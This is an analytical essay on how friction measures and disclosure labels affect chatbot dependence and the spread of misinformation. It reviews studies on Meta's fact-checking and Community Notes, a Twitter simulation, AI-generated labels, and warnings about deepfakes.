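The evidence for changing the product is a bit better, but far from proof. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents rated two chatbots, a warm, relational one and a "transparent" one that was open about being a machine. They felt less emotionally close to the transparent one (2.83 against 3.62 on average) and found it about as helpful. This suggests that a developer can reduce attachment without making the chatbot less useful. However, the transparent chatbot combined disclosure with a cooler tone, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The ratings also don't measure dependence that builds up over months.

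*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, which randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, by text or by one of two voices, with different kinds of conversation. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness or emotional dependence. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more, in which case a session limit would reduce their use without making them less lonely.

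### Paternalism and evasion

Critics object that friction overrides choices people are entitled to make. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that bans and age checks would cut children off from useful tools without protecting them. She works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Namvarpour and colleagues give this objection some support, since many of the posts they studied described companions as a source of comfort or a safe way to rehearse difficult conversations.

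The objection has little force when the harm falls on somebody else. For example, refusing to write attack code for a criminal protects his victims. The objection is also weaker when the obstacle only delays a choice, as Frischmann's speed bumps do, or is only a minor inconvenience, as when someone with a headache has to buy a smaller pack of painkillers. And removing deliberate friction wouldn't free people from outside influence. Atleson points out that companies already add obstacles when it suits them, for example to stop customers from cancelling a subscription.

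Session limits for adults would be harder to defend, because they restrict the same person they are supposed to protect. Limits for children are easier to justify, but they require a way to tell who is a child. Most of the state laws apply their rules for minors only if the provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18, so a teenager who lies convincingly about his age can avoid them. According to Brinsa, New York's law closes this gap by treating every user as a child until proven an adult. That makes it more paternalistic than the others, since it also restricts adults who would rather not prove their age.

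Friction can reduce harm even when many people evade it. Buckley and Gunnell cite a London study, conducted three years after the pack limits began, in which 46% of people who came to hospital after an overdose had bought paracetamol in ways that went against the spirit of the rules. National deaths still fell. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* reports from earlier interviews that most people had thought about the overdose only very briefly beforehand. This is one likely reason for the fall, because limits that can be evaded can still help if the impulse passes before someone finds a way round them.

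## The case for using both

A delay can outlast an impulse, and it can also give someone time to find out whether a claim is true. A false story may do most of its spreading within hours, while a fact-checker may need a day or more to refute it. People who want to combine disclosure and friction argue that each supplies what the other lacks. Friction slows the story while the fact-checker works, and the platform then uses the fact-checker's finding to decide whether to slow the story further or let it spread. Johansson, Enock and colleagues (2022), in *How can we combat online misinformation?*, accordingly put fact-check labels, demotion and removal in the same stage of their framework, when a platform tries to curb a falsehood as it spreads.

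The argument depends on the information being correct and arriving while some of the spread can still be prevented.

### Meta's combined policy

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, built its misinformation policy on this idea. Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* sums it up as "remove, reduce, inform". Meta removes falsehoods only in limited cases, such as those likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with voting. For most others it relies on reducing and informing, and a single fact-check triggers both. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the process outside the United States runs roughly as follows:

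1. Software picks out posts that are likely to be false, using signals such as comments that express disbelief. Meta may show these posts lower in the feed until somebody has reviewed them.
2. An independent fact-checker rates the post.
3. Meta adds a notice to a post rated False, Altered, Partly False or Missing Context, and warns people who try to share it. It also cuts the distribution of False and Altered posts sharply, and of Partly False posts by less.
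4. Software finds identical and nearly identical copies and treats them the same way.
5. Accounts that repeatedly share False or Altered posts lose reach and the ability to earn money from their content.

The first step uses friction to allow time for information, and the third uses information to decide where to apply friction. The fourth step lets the system work at scale. Meta's partners published only about 300 US fact-checks in January 2020, but matching software helped label about 180 million pieces of content that year, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

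### What changed in 2025

Meta gave up the first step before the others. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* traces this to August 2024, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a congressional committee chairman that the company would stop demoting posts that were still waiting for a fact-check. Zuckerberg regretted that Meta had temporarily limited stories about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son, for fear that they came from a Russian hacking operation. The episode shows the price of buying time: a platform that slows stories first and checks them later will sometimes slow one that it should have left alone. (Meta's guidance for other countries, updated in April 2025, still allows demotion before review.)

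In January 2025 Meta announced the end of fact-checking in the United States. It also told the teams that rank posts to stop penalising misinformation, according to sources and an internal document that Platformer obtained. Meta replaced the fact-checks with Community Notes, which volunteers write and which appear only if contributors who usually disagree find them helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* confirms that a note does not affect how widely a post can spread. For posts that Meta does not remove, Americans now get disclosure without demotion, while fact-checks in other countries can still trigger both.

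The difference may not last. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, where it plans to move away from fact-checking once it is confident that notes work well. Its Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, urged it to keep fact-checking alongside notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

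Two estimates of how much the old policy protected Americans are very far apart. According to Platformer, Meta found in its own analyses that its software could reduce the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%. In *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, Cage, Gallo and colleagues (2025) estimate that a fact-check reduces the circulation of misinformation by about 8%. One of them worked as a fact-checker at the French news agency AFP for 18 months and recorded which stories the team considered, so the researchers could compare stories that AFP checked with similar ones that it did not.

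The two figures probably measure different things. A fact-check can't undo the views a story got before the fact-check was published, and it may miss posts that tell the same story in another form. Meta's software may also have demoted some of the stories AFP didn't check, which would make the fact-checks look less effective than the whole system was. The 8%, which comes from outside researchers who used a comparison group, is the better guide to what one more fact-check achieves. The 90% is closer to the effect demotion can have on a hoax once the system has detected it.

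The French study does not show that the combination beat either part alone, because the policy imposed labels and penalties at the same time. Indicator's *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement* notes that users' own behaviour, as well as demotion, may explain part of the drop. People deleted their posts more than twice as often after a fact-check, and those whose posts appeared in fact-checked stories became less likely to share misinformation later. They may have been embarrassed by the label or worried about the penalties.

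By one count, Meta's Community Notes operate on a much smaller scale than the fact-checking they replaced. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compares the roughly 50,000 notes published in the US over a year and a half with the 49.34 million pieces of content that carried fact-check labels in the EU in 2025. Mündges coordinates a network of European fact-checkers and so has a stake in the matter, but the figures are Meta's. The most likely reason for the gap is that software could extend a fact-check to duplicates at once, whereas contributors must agree before Meta adds a note to a matching post. Meta replies that notes now label twice as many US posts a day as fact-checking did, which is hard to reconcile with 180 million labels in a year unless Meta is leaving out the duplicates.

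### A simulation of combined measures

Platforms rarely change one measure at a time, so Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) used a simulation in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*. They based it on 10.5 million Twitter posts about misleading stories from the 2020 US election, drawn from 454 bursts in which a story spread rapidly.

The model borrows from research on diseases that a few "super-spreaders" pass to many people. It divides each event into five-minute steps and predicts the number of posts in each:

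*E[yₜ] = exp(α + βvₜ₋₁)*

*vₜ = vₜ₋₁ × δe^(−λt) + xₜ₋₁*

*yₜ* is the number of posts in step *t*, and *E[yₜ]* is its expected value. *v* is virality, or how visible the topic is across Twitter at that moment. *x* is the logarithm of the total number of followers of everyone who has just posted. *α* sets the background level of discussion, and *β* sets how strongly visibility leads to new posts. Each post therefore makes the topic more visible, which produces more posts. *δ* and *λ* make virality fade as newer topics compete for attention and fewer people are left who haven't seen the story.

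The researchers estimated these numbers separately for each event and then replayed all the events 500 times. With no intervention, the simulation produced 10.8 million posts, close to the real total.

They then changed one quantity at a time. To model removal, they set new posts to zero from a chosen moment. A virality circuit breaker slows a fast-spreading topic without removing it, for example by no longer recommending it, and they modeled this by multiplying *v* by 0.9. A nudge, such as a prompt to think about accuracy, makes people share less, and they modeled this by shrinking every account's following. The table gives the cuts in total engagement (all tweets, retweets, quote tweets and replies). The ranges are 89% credible intervals, which cover the uncertainty within the model but not the chance that the model is wrong.

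| Scenario | What it covers | Cut in engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all posts on the topic after 30 minutes | Every event | 93.8% (92.9–94.4) |
| Remove all posts on the topic after four hours | Every event | 55.6% (50.7–59.2) |
| Cut virality by 10% after four hours | Every event | 45.3% (39.4–49.8) |
| Nudge that lowers sharing by 10% | Every account that posts | 26.4% (18.1–33.5) |
| Modest combination | Circuit breaker on 5% of content, nudge on everyone, bans for some accounts | 53.3% (48.2–58.2) |
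| Stronger combination | Circuit breaker on 10% of content, stronger nudge on everyone, bans for more accounts | 63.0% (58.4–66.9) |

The results for removal and the circuit breaker alone assume that the platform catches every event. If it removed only a fifth of events after 30 minutes, and those were of average size, engagement would fall by about 19% (0.2 × 93.8%), which is less than the 10% nudge achieves.

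A 10% cut in virality can also reduce posts by much more than 10%, because the number of posts depends exponentially on virality. If *βv* were 5 at some moment, to take an invented figure, cutting *v* by a tenth would lower *βv* to 4.5 and reduce expected posts in the next step by 39%. Virality is a quantity inside the model, so a platform would have to find out by trial which change to its feed produces a 10% cut.

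#### What does the work in the combination

In the modest combination, the circuit breaker cuts virality by 10% after two hours. After four hours, the platform removes a fifth of the affected content, or 1% of all content. The nudge lowers sharing by 10%. Accounts that Twitter had removed by early 2021 stay banned. A three-strikes rule also bans verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers after they take part in three incidents. The stronger version doubles both the share of content the circuit breaker affects and the cut in virality, halves the response times, doubles the nudge's effect and lowers the follower threshold to 50,000.

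Modest measures together cut engagement by 53.3%, which none of them achieves alone at a realistic level. Most of that reduction must come from the nudge and the bans, because the circuit breaker and removal touch only 5% of content. Even if those two measures stopped all of that content, they would avert only about 5% of engagement, assuming events of average size.

The simulation's result supports using both strategies, since a nudge mainly prompts people and a ban is friction. It is much weaker evidence that the two help each other in the way supporters describe, because in the model a label cannot improve the targeting of a demotion and a delay cannot give a fact-checker time to finish. The researchers also chose the response times and the share of content caught, so the simulation shows what several measures could do together if they worked as assumed.

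The simulated bans also rely on hindsight. Twitter removed several of the repeat offenders only after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, but the simulation removes them from an election that had already happened. A platform facing a new election would not know in advance which accounts to ban.

#### From engagement to harm

Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test their results in an experiment, that they modelled a single platform, and that the effect on harm remains unclear. They also assume that nobody moves a blocked story to another app. They exclude events about Dominion, a voting-machine company at the centre of some of the most prominent false claims of fraud, because discussion of those events stayed high for long periods. The model may therefore fit short bursts of discussion better than the long-running stories that did the most damage.

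Reducing engagement may not reduce false beliefs. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) describe a field experiment, run during the same election, that reduced how much people saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), exposure fell by about 70% among more than 15,000 users over three months, with no measurable change in beliefs.

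The simulation's data also predate the wide use of generative AI. Meta matches fact-checks to copies of the checked content, but generally does not extend them to posts that make a similar claim in different words. This gap was smaller when rewording a story or remaking an image took effort. With these tools, someone can now generate hundreds of versions, each different enough that a fact-check of one does not apply to the rest.

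### Layers that fail together

People often defend combining measures on the grounds that one catches what another misses. This works well only if the measures miss different things. Suppose that labels and demotion each miss 30% of false posts. If their misses are unrelated, only 9% of false posts escape both (0.3 × 0.3). If one detector triggers both measures, 30% escape both, because the second measure catches nothing that the first missed.

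Meta's policy was close to the second case. Labels, demotion and penalties for repeat offenders all depended on the same ratings and matching software, and software also helped choose what fact-checkers saw. When Donald Trump caught COVID-19 in 2020, Columbia Journalism Review found over 1,100 Facebook and Instagram posts that repeated claims Meta's partners had debunked, and fewer than half of the posts carried a label. The Review did not measure demotion, but a post the software had failed to match would probably have escaped demotion as well as labeling.

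The Carter Center's *The Big Lie and Big Tech* looked at the 20 most shared links about voter fraud from sites that repeatedly published misinformation, and found labels on only four. Some of the other 16 may have been accurate, since such sites also publish accurate information. The gap looks larger for COVID vaccines. UTS cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts had 46 times the total impact of everything fact-checkers flagged.

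The Facebook and Instagram experiment has the same limitation. The researchers counted a source as untrustworthy only if fact-checkers had caught it at least twice, so users may have kept seeing misleading posts from sources that nobody had caught. This is one reason its result doesn't prove that misinformation is harmless.

People can also learn what a shared system doesn't cover. In 2020 Meta reduced the reach of Pages that repeatedly shared misinformation, but not of individual users who did the same. Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg's Immoderate Proposal* argues that this pushed misinformation towards users' accounts, and reports that less than 1% of users spread most of it. Meta extended the penalty to users soon after that year's election.

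The harms of false alarms add up in the same way. If a fact-checker wrongly rates a true post False, the post gets a label and a smaller audience, and its author moves closer to further penalties. A combined policy therefore needs a more accurate detector than a label alone would.

One remedy is to use measures that don't depend on identifying false posts. A nudge shown to everybody before they share, or a limit on how fast any post can be forwarded, still works when the detector fails, although it also slows true stories. A circuit breaker could respond only to how fast a post is spreading. This would come closest to the original argument, because it would allow time to judge whether the post is true without requiring that judgment first.

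Another remedy is to use both professional fact-checkers and the users who write community notes. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had debunked since April 2025 carried a community note. Mantzarlis concludes that notes can't replace fact-checkers. The small overlap also suggests that the two groups look at different posts. If so, a platform that used both would cover more posts than one that used either alone.

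They are not fully independent, though. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* says that professional fact-checkers are among the most-cited sources in published notes on X, where the system originated. If a platform stops paying fact-checkers, its volunteers may have less to cite.

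## Whether labels change what people believe and share

Experiments can separate a label's effect from that of demotion and other measures. Researchers show people the same post, randomly choose who sees it with a label, and compare what the two groups believe and would share.

### Process labels and harm labels

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. One post implied that Donald Trump had confronted police officers while they arrested him in New York, and another that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. Participants first rated how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. They then did an unrelated task, which drew their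 attention away from the label, and rated how much they believed the claim.

The first experiment, in October 2023, compared no label with four labels: "AI-generated", "artificial", "manipulated" and "false". The second, in December 2023, separately varied the label's description of the process (the image was AI-generated, or somebody had edited it) and its warning of harm (the image could mislead people).

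Taken together, the labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. An effect of 0.21 means that if we randomly picked one person who saw a label and one who didn't, the person without a label would believe the claim more strongly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if labels had no effect. This assumes that answers follow a bell curve. The labels therefore changed some people's beliefs but left most people's roughly the same.

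The plain "AI-generated" label, the one most like those on large platforms, had a weaker effect on belief in the first experiment (0.14) than "manipulated" (0.27). Its effect was also smaller than that of "false" (0.23), though chance could explain that gap. The labels differed more in how they affected what people intended to do. The AI label lowered stated willingness to share by only 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The other three labels in the first experiment reduced intentions to share, like and look for more information.

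The experiments don't prove that AI labels affect belief but not sharing. The margin of error for sharing in the first experiment runs from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.08, so the true effect on sharing could be as large as the effect on belief.

Participants found the AI label more useful than "false" or "misleading" for understanding how the image was made, which is all a process label is meant to explain. A label combining "AI-generated" with "could mislead people" lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Neither part strengthened the other's effect, but a platform worried about deception would do better with both than with "AI-generated" alone.

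"False" labels have a larger advantage over "AI-generated" labels on text. In the first of two experiments in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), nearly 2,000 Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true, and rated either the headlines' accuracy or their own willingness to share them. An "AI-generated" label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points and a "false" label by 9.33. The "false" label reduced sharing (by 0.52 points on a six-point scale) about as much as belief (by 0.58).

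This fits earlier research on fact-checkers' labels, from which Wittenberg and colleagues conclude that labelling a post as false generally reduces both belief and sharing, even among people inclined to dismiss the labels as biased. But somebody has to check the claim first. On Altay and Gilardi's figures, AI labels would have to reach about three and a half times as many false headlines as "false" labels to lower ratings by the same total amount (9.33 ÷ 2.66). That might be feasible if software can apply AI labels automatically, but the software would also label true headlines written by AI.

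### Arguments that persuade with or without a label

Labels seem to do little to reduce the persuasive effect of AI-written arguments. Such an argument can change people's minds without deceiving them about who wrote it, whereas a fake photograph misleads by appearing to record an event. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that Stanford HAI's brief describes. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, from 0 to 100. Each person then read a message in favour of the policy, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated their support again. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told the third nothing about the author.

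The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. The shift was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label, with a margin of error from 1.73 points smaller to 1.96 points larger. Even at the low end, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect. Of the participants who got the AI label, 94.6% believed that AI was the author, so they hadn't overlooked it. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate the message seemed or on willingness to share it.

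Two features of the design may have kept the label from making the messages less persuasive. Calling the model an expert could have made it sound more authoritative than "AI-generated" alone would have. The researchers had also corrected any factual errors, and it is reasonable to accept a sound argument whoever wrote it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a label won't make AI-written political messages less persuasive, but much weaker evidence about labels on lies. Few people have firm views on the policies tested, and a label might matter more, or less, on a subject like abortion.

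In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave 3,861 British adults an article about a universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the line "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also made readers less interested in the policy, but it did not measurably change their support for it or their general worry about online misinformation.

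These results represent the general public better than most, because the researchers drew their sample at random from postal addresses, while most label experiments use volunteers from online panels. Wang and colleagues also told a random half of participants beforehand what generative AI can do. They expected this to increase the loss of perceived accuracy caused by the label, but it reduced the loss. When they ran the survey in mid-2024, 53% of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. If a short explanation weakens the label's effect, years of familiarity may weaken it further.

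### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

Someone who knows that a video is fake should, in principle, give its content no weight as evidence. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, to test whether people do this. In the first two, participants watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers had made the deepfake by swapping one actor's face for another's. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Afterwards, everyone rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning that it was impossible to say.

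The second experiment also included a real version of the video and a general warning that deepfakes exist, which did not mention the video. The table gives the average guilt ratings.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

A control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession, and gave an average guilt rating of −0.29. Compared with this group, people who saw the deepfake without a warning rated guilt 2.43 points higher. The specific warning reduced that difference by 1.52 points, or about 63%. That is a large effect for a warning, although the groups were small (34 to 48 people) and the percentage is rough. Clark and Lewandowsky are concerned about the remaining third or so of the deepfake's effect.

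Part of that remainder could come from people who didn't believe the warning, so the researchers looked separately at those who did. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning and the deepfake agreed that the video was fake. Their average guilt rating was still 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, and 28 of the 52 relied on the video when they explained why Carter was guilty. The third experiment used a newer AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. Of the 30 people who accepted that this video was fake, 15 still used it to conclude that she had done so. (This experiment had no control video, so it can't show how much of the influence remained.)

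These groups include people who thought the video was only "maybe" a deepfake, and they could reasonably give the confession some weight. Clark and Lewandowsky also note that participants were judging a fictional man in a fake video inside a made-up scenario, and some may have lost track of which of these the question was about. The researchers can't rule out that this explains part of the effect. In their defence, they point out that film audiences judge characters guilty while knowing that the film is fiction. But that comparison also supports the concern, because participants may have answered as film viewers would, about what Carter did in the story. Their written explanations showed no sign of such confusion, which is reassuring but not conclusive.

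The general warning did not make people more likely to think the deepfake was fake, but it lowered guilt ratings for both videos, including the real confession. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend that platforms avoid such warnings altogether, because they can make people doubt real evidence.

#### The 2026 follow-up

Clark and Lewandowsky then joined a team that ran two much larger experiments, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026). The team recruited 1,250 people in the UK for each experiment. Everyone read a summary of a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. Before watching, half of these viewers saw a warning that the video was a deepfake and its content was likely to be false.

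The warning again worked partially. The reported results imply that it lowered guilt ratings by about 0.76 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second. If one person were picked at random from each group in the first experiment, the person who hadn't seen the warning would find the politician guiltier about 70% of the time. But people who saw the warning still gave higher guilt ratings than those who had read only the summary.

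The second experiment tested whether attacking the witness's credibility would make the warning more effective. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The warning lowered guilt ratings by about 0.73 standard deviations when she was introduced as a doctor, but only 0.27 when she was introduced as a fraudster. People who had heard about the fraud probably already discounted what she said, so the warning had less influence to remove. Together, the warning and the fraud introduction cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with the doctor introduction and no warning.

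Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning leaves part of the story unexplained. Someone who rejects the accusation no longer knows who was driving, and may keep relying on the accusation because nothing has replaced it. If so, a warning that also explained what happened should work better than one that only called the video fake. They didn't test this, and for many deepfakes nobody knows the truth in time to include it in a warning.

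People may also rely more on what they see in a video than on the warning. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, 32 of the 52 people who accepted that the video was fake mentioned a feature of the video itself, such as a visual flaw, while 22 mentioned the warning. If viewers accept a warning partly because they can see flaws, warnings may become less convincing as deepfakes improve.

### True claims and unlabelled posts

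A label helps people judge what is true only if it lowers belief in false claims more than in true ones. "AI-generated" labels often don't do this. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, the label lowered belief in true and false headlines by similar amounts. It also lowered belief in headlines that humans had written and the researchers had deliberately mislabelled.

In their second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the US and the UK, they tested why the label lowered ratings. Some participants read a definition of "AI-generated" before they saw the headlines. The label had no significant effect if the definition was that AI had only polished a journalist's text or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. If the definition was that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered ratings about as much as it did with no definition. People apparently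 assume the most extreme case unless told otherwise. A more specific label could therefore avoid lowering ratings for legitimate uses of AI, such as tidying up a reporter's prose, although few users are likely to read a definition in the middle of a feed.

Images with captions complicate the problem, because a true or false story can be illustrated with either a real photograph or an AI-made image. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge news posts with all four combinations. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-generated" labels on all the AI-made images and only on those, and a third saw some labels on the wrong images.

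Labels might have made people more careful about every post, or at least about the labelled ones. Instead, participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for "false":

- They became better at rejecting false claims with AI-made images. They judged 84.9% of these posts correctly when the image had a label, and 82.1% when it didn't.
- They became less likely to believe true claims with AI-made images.
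- They became more likely to believe false claims with real photographs, which had no label.

To see whether people had become better judges overall, the researchers used a measure from signal detection theory:

*d′ = z(H) − z(FA)*

*H* is the share of true claims that a person rates as true, and *FA* is the share of false claims rated as true. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. If someone can't tell true from false at all, the two shares are equal and *d′* is zero. Becoming more suspicious of everything lowers both shares but need not change *d′*. The average *d′* was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone with no bias toward answering true or false, judging equal numbers of true and false claims, that is roughly the difference between 59% and 58% correct. The decline is tiny and only just statistically significant, so it is poor evidence that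 labels do harm overall, but better evidence that they didn't help, at least with this mix of posts. The same shortcut would work better in a feed where nearly all the AI-made images were deceptive.

Lower trust in true claims is a drawback, because people may already be too sceptical. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis of 67 papers, which found that people are more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news.

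#### Does the missing label reassure people?

The greater belief in lies paired with real photographs looks like the implied truth effect. Three other sets of experiments are relevant to this effect, but their results seem to conflict.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-made or AI-altered images, and asked whether the event in each post had really happened. The researchers labelled three of the six AI images at random, as "AI-generated" for one group and "misleading" for another. A third group saw no labels. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about 0.05.

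*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people. Labelling AI images made people less willing to believe or share political posts even when the claims were true, and labelling only some images made the unlabelled content seem more authentic.

Altay and Gilardi, by contrast, found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines, perhaps partly because people treat a photograph as evidence but a headline as just a claim, so they have less reason to ask whether a headline is authentic. The findings also conflict less than they appear to. In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, unlabelled headlines gained 0.04 points on the six-point scale, while labelled ones lost 0.11. The gain could be due to chance, but it is relatively larger than the one in Germany, and the experiment was probably too small to detect an effect of this size.

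The German figures give an idea of when the side effect would cancel the benefit. Suppose that each label lowers belief in a fake image by one unit and that each unlabelled fake gains a fifth of a unit. If labels reach a share *c* of the fakes, the two effects balance when:

*c = (1 − c) ÷ 5, so c = 1/6*

Belief in fakes falls overall if more than about 17% of them are labelled, and rises if fewer are. This assumes that a missing label reassures people just as much when labels are rare. That is unlikely, since people who hardly ever see a label have little reason to notice that one is missing. The calculation also leaves out real photographs, which people should see as more authentic. Still, it suggests that labelling half of all fakes would do some net good, while labelling a small fraction might not.

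The Debrief describes a study of science posts, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, in which AI labels sometimes made misinformation more credible and correct information less so. By contrast, labels made misinformation less credible in both image experiments that tested false claims. Some readers may consider a machine more objective than a person about science, but that is speculation until somebody repeats the study.

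### Community notes on X

Survey participants only report what they would share, but X's community notes provide evidence about what people actually share on a large platform. A community note works as a harm label that usually explains why a post is misleading and links to a source.

Outside researchers can't randomize which notes X displays, so *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compares posts that displayed a note with similar posts that didn't. The researchers tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, choosing the weights so that the average matched the post's reposts, likes, replies and views up to the moment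 its note appeared. Any later difference between the post and the average is their estimate of the note's effect. As a check, they pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did, and correctly found no effect during that hour.

| | Fall after the note appeared | Fall over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
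| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The figures in the second column are much smaller because notes arrive late. Without a note, the average post would have collected 2,234 reposts, and the note prevented 259 of them. If those 259 were 46.1% of the reposts still to come, only about 560 remained when the note appeared, and three-quarters of the reposting had already happened. Views fell less than reposts, so many people still saw the misleading posts but shared them less often. Notes had larger effects on posts with images or video, and on posts where the note's author raised concerns about altered media, which is encouraging for their use against deepfakes.

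Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, estimated a larger effect, with reposts falling by 62% after a note appeared. They collected 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024 and matched posts that displayed a note with similar ones that did not. Delay was just as much of a problem, because half of the notes that X displayed took more than 18.1 hours to appear, while a typical post with a note had received half of its first 36 hours' reposts in about six hours.

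#### Conflicting estimates

The gap between 46% and 62% is probably because Slaughter and colleagues studied only posts from the programme's first year, when notes were less effective. Chuai and colleagues found that notes cut reposts by about 25% in the programme's first month and about 70% by the end of their study. The two studies also measured different periods after the note, up to 12 hours in one and 48 in the other.

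X's randomised test, which Slaughter and colleagues cite, found a smaller effect. People who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the post. That figure measures only individual decisions, while the other two also include their knock-on effects. When someone doesn't repost, her followers don't see the post from her, and some of them would have reposted it too, so a modest change in individual behaviour can grow into a larger change in total reposts. X's ranking software may also reduce the total further, if it shows a post to fewer people once it gets fewer likes.

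A more serious conflict is over whether notes have any effect. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, point out that Chuai and co-authors reported a fall of about 61% in one analysis and no effect on engagement with misinformation in another. Timing can explain much of this too. Notes can sharply reduce a post's spread after they appear but barely change its total, especially in an average over many posts whose notes came late or never appeared. The 11.6% fall in total reposts is therefore the fairest single estimate of a displayed note's effect in 2023, and the 46–62% range indicates what faster notes might achieve.

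#### What authors do after a note

Notes also affect the people who wrote the posts. Chuai and colleagues found that authors deleted 17.3% of posts with a displayed note, compared with 9.8% of posts without one. Facebook users also deleted more posts after fact-checks. Deletion stops a post completely, which no label does. But a note doesn't necessarily drive away an author's audience. Borenstein and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wirtschafter and Majumder in which users gained followers, likes and engagement after one of their posts received a note. This is weak evidence that notes backfire, because attention from a viral post could produce the same pattern without the note.

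### Why the results differ

A label's effect depends a good deal on its wording. An "AI-generated" label gives viewers of a fake arrest photo important information, because the photo was the evidence that the arrest happened, but it doesn't help readers much in judging whether a policy argument is right. Labels that call a post false or misleading address the claim directly, and there is clearer evidence that they reduce sharing. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, "manipulated" and "false" labels reduced intended sharing, but "AI-generated" labels didn't. All were tested in the same survey, so the survey setting can't be the only reason for the AI label's weak result. Giving reasons may also help. Borenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted community notes more than flags that gave no reasons.

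Prominence probably matters almost as much. Wittenberg and colleagues put a small banner below the image, and some participants said they had missed it at first. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning on a separate screen that delayed the video for at least five seconds, so it was also partly friction. They measured effects two to three times as large. The comparison is loose because they measured a different outcome, guilt in a fictional case, but it agrees with the earlier finding that people overlook passive warnings and notice full-page ones.

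Surveys may overstate how much labels affect people in daily use, since participants look at one post at a time and researchers ask them directly whether they believe it. A person scrolling through a feed looks at each post for a few seconds and may never consider whether to believe it. But surveys also miss effects that build up as a post passes from one user to the next.

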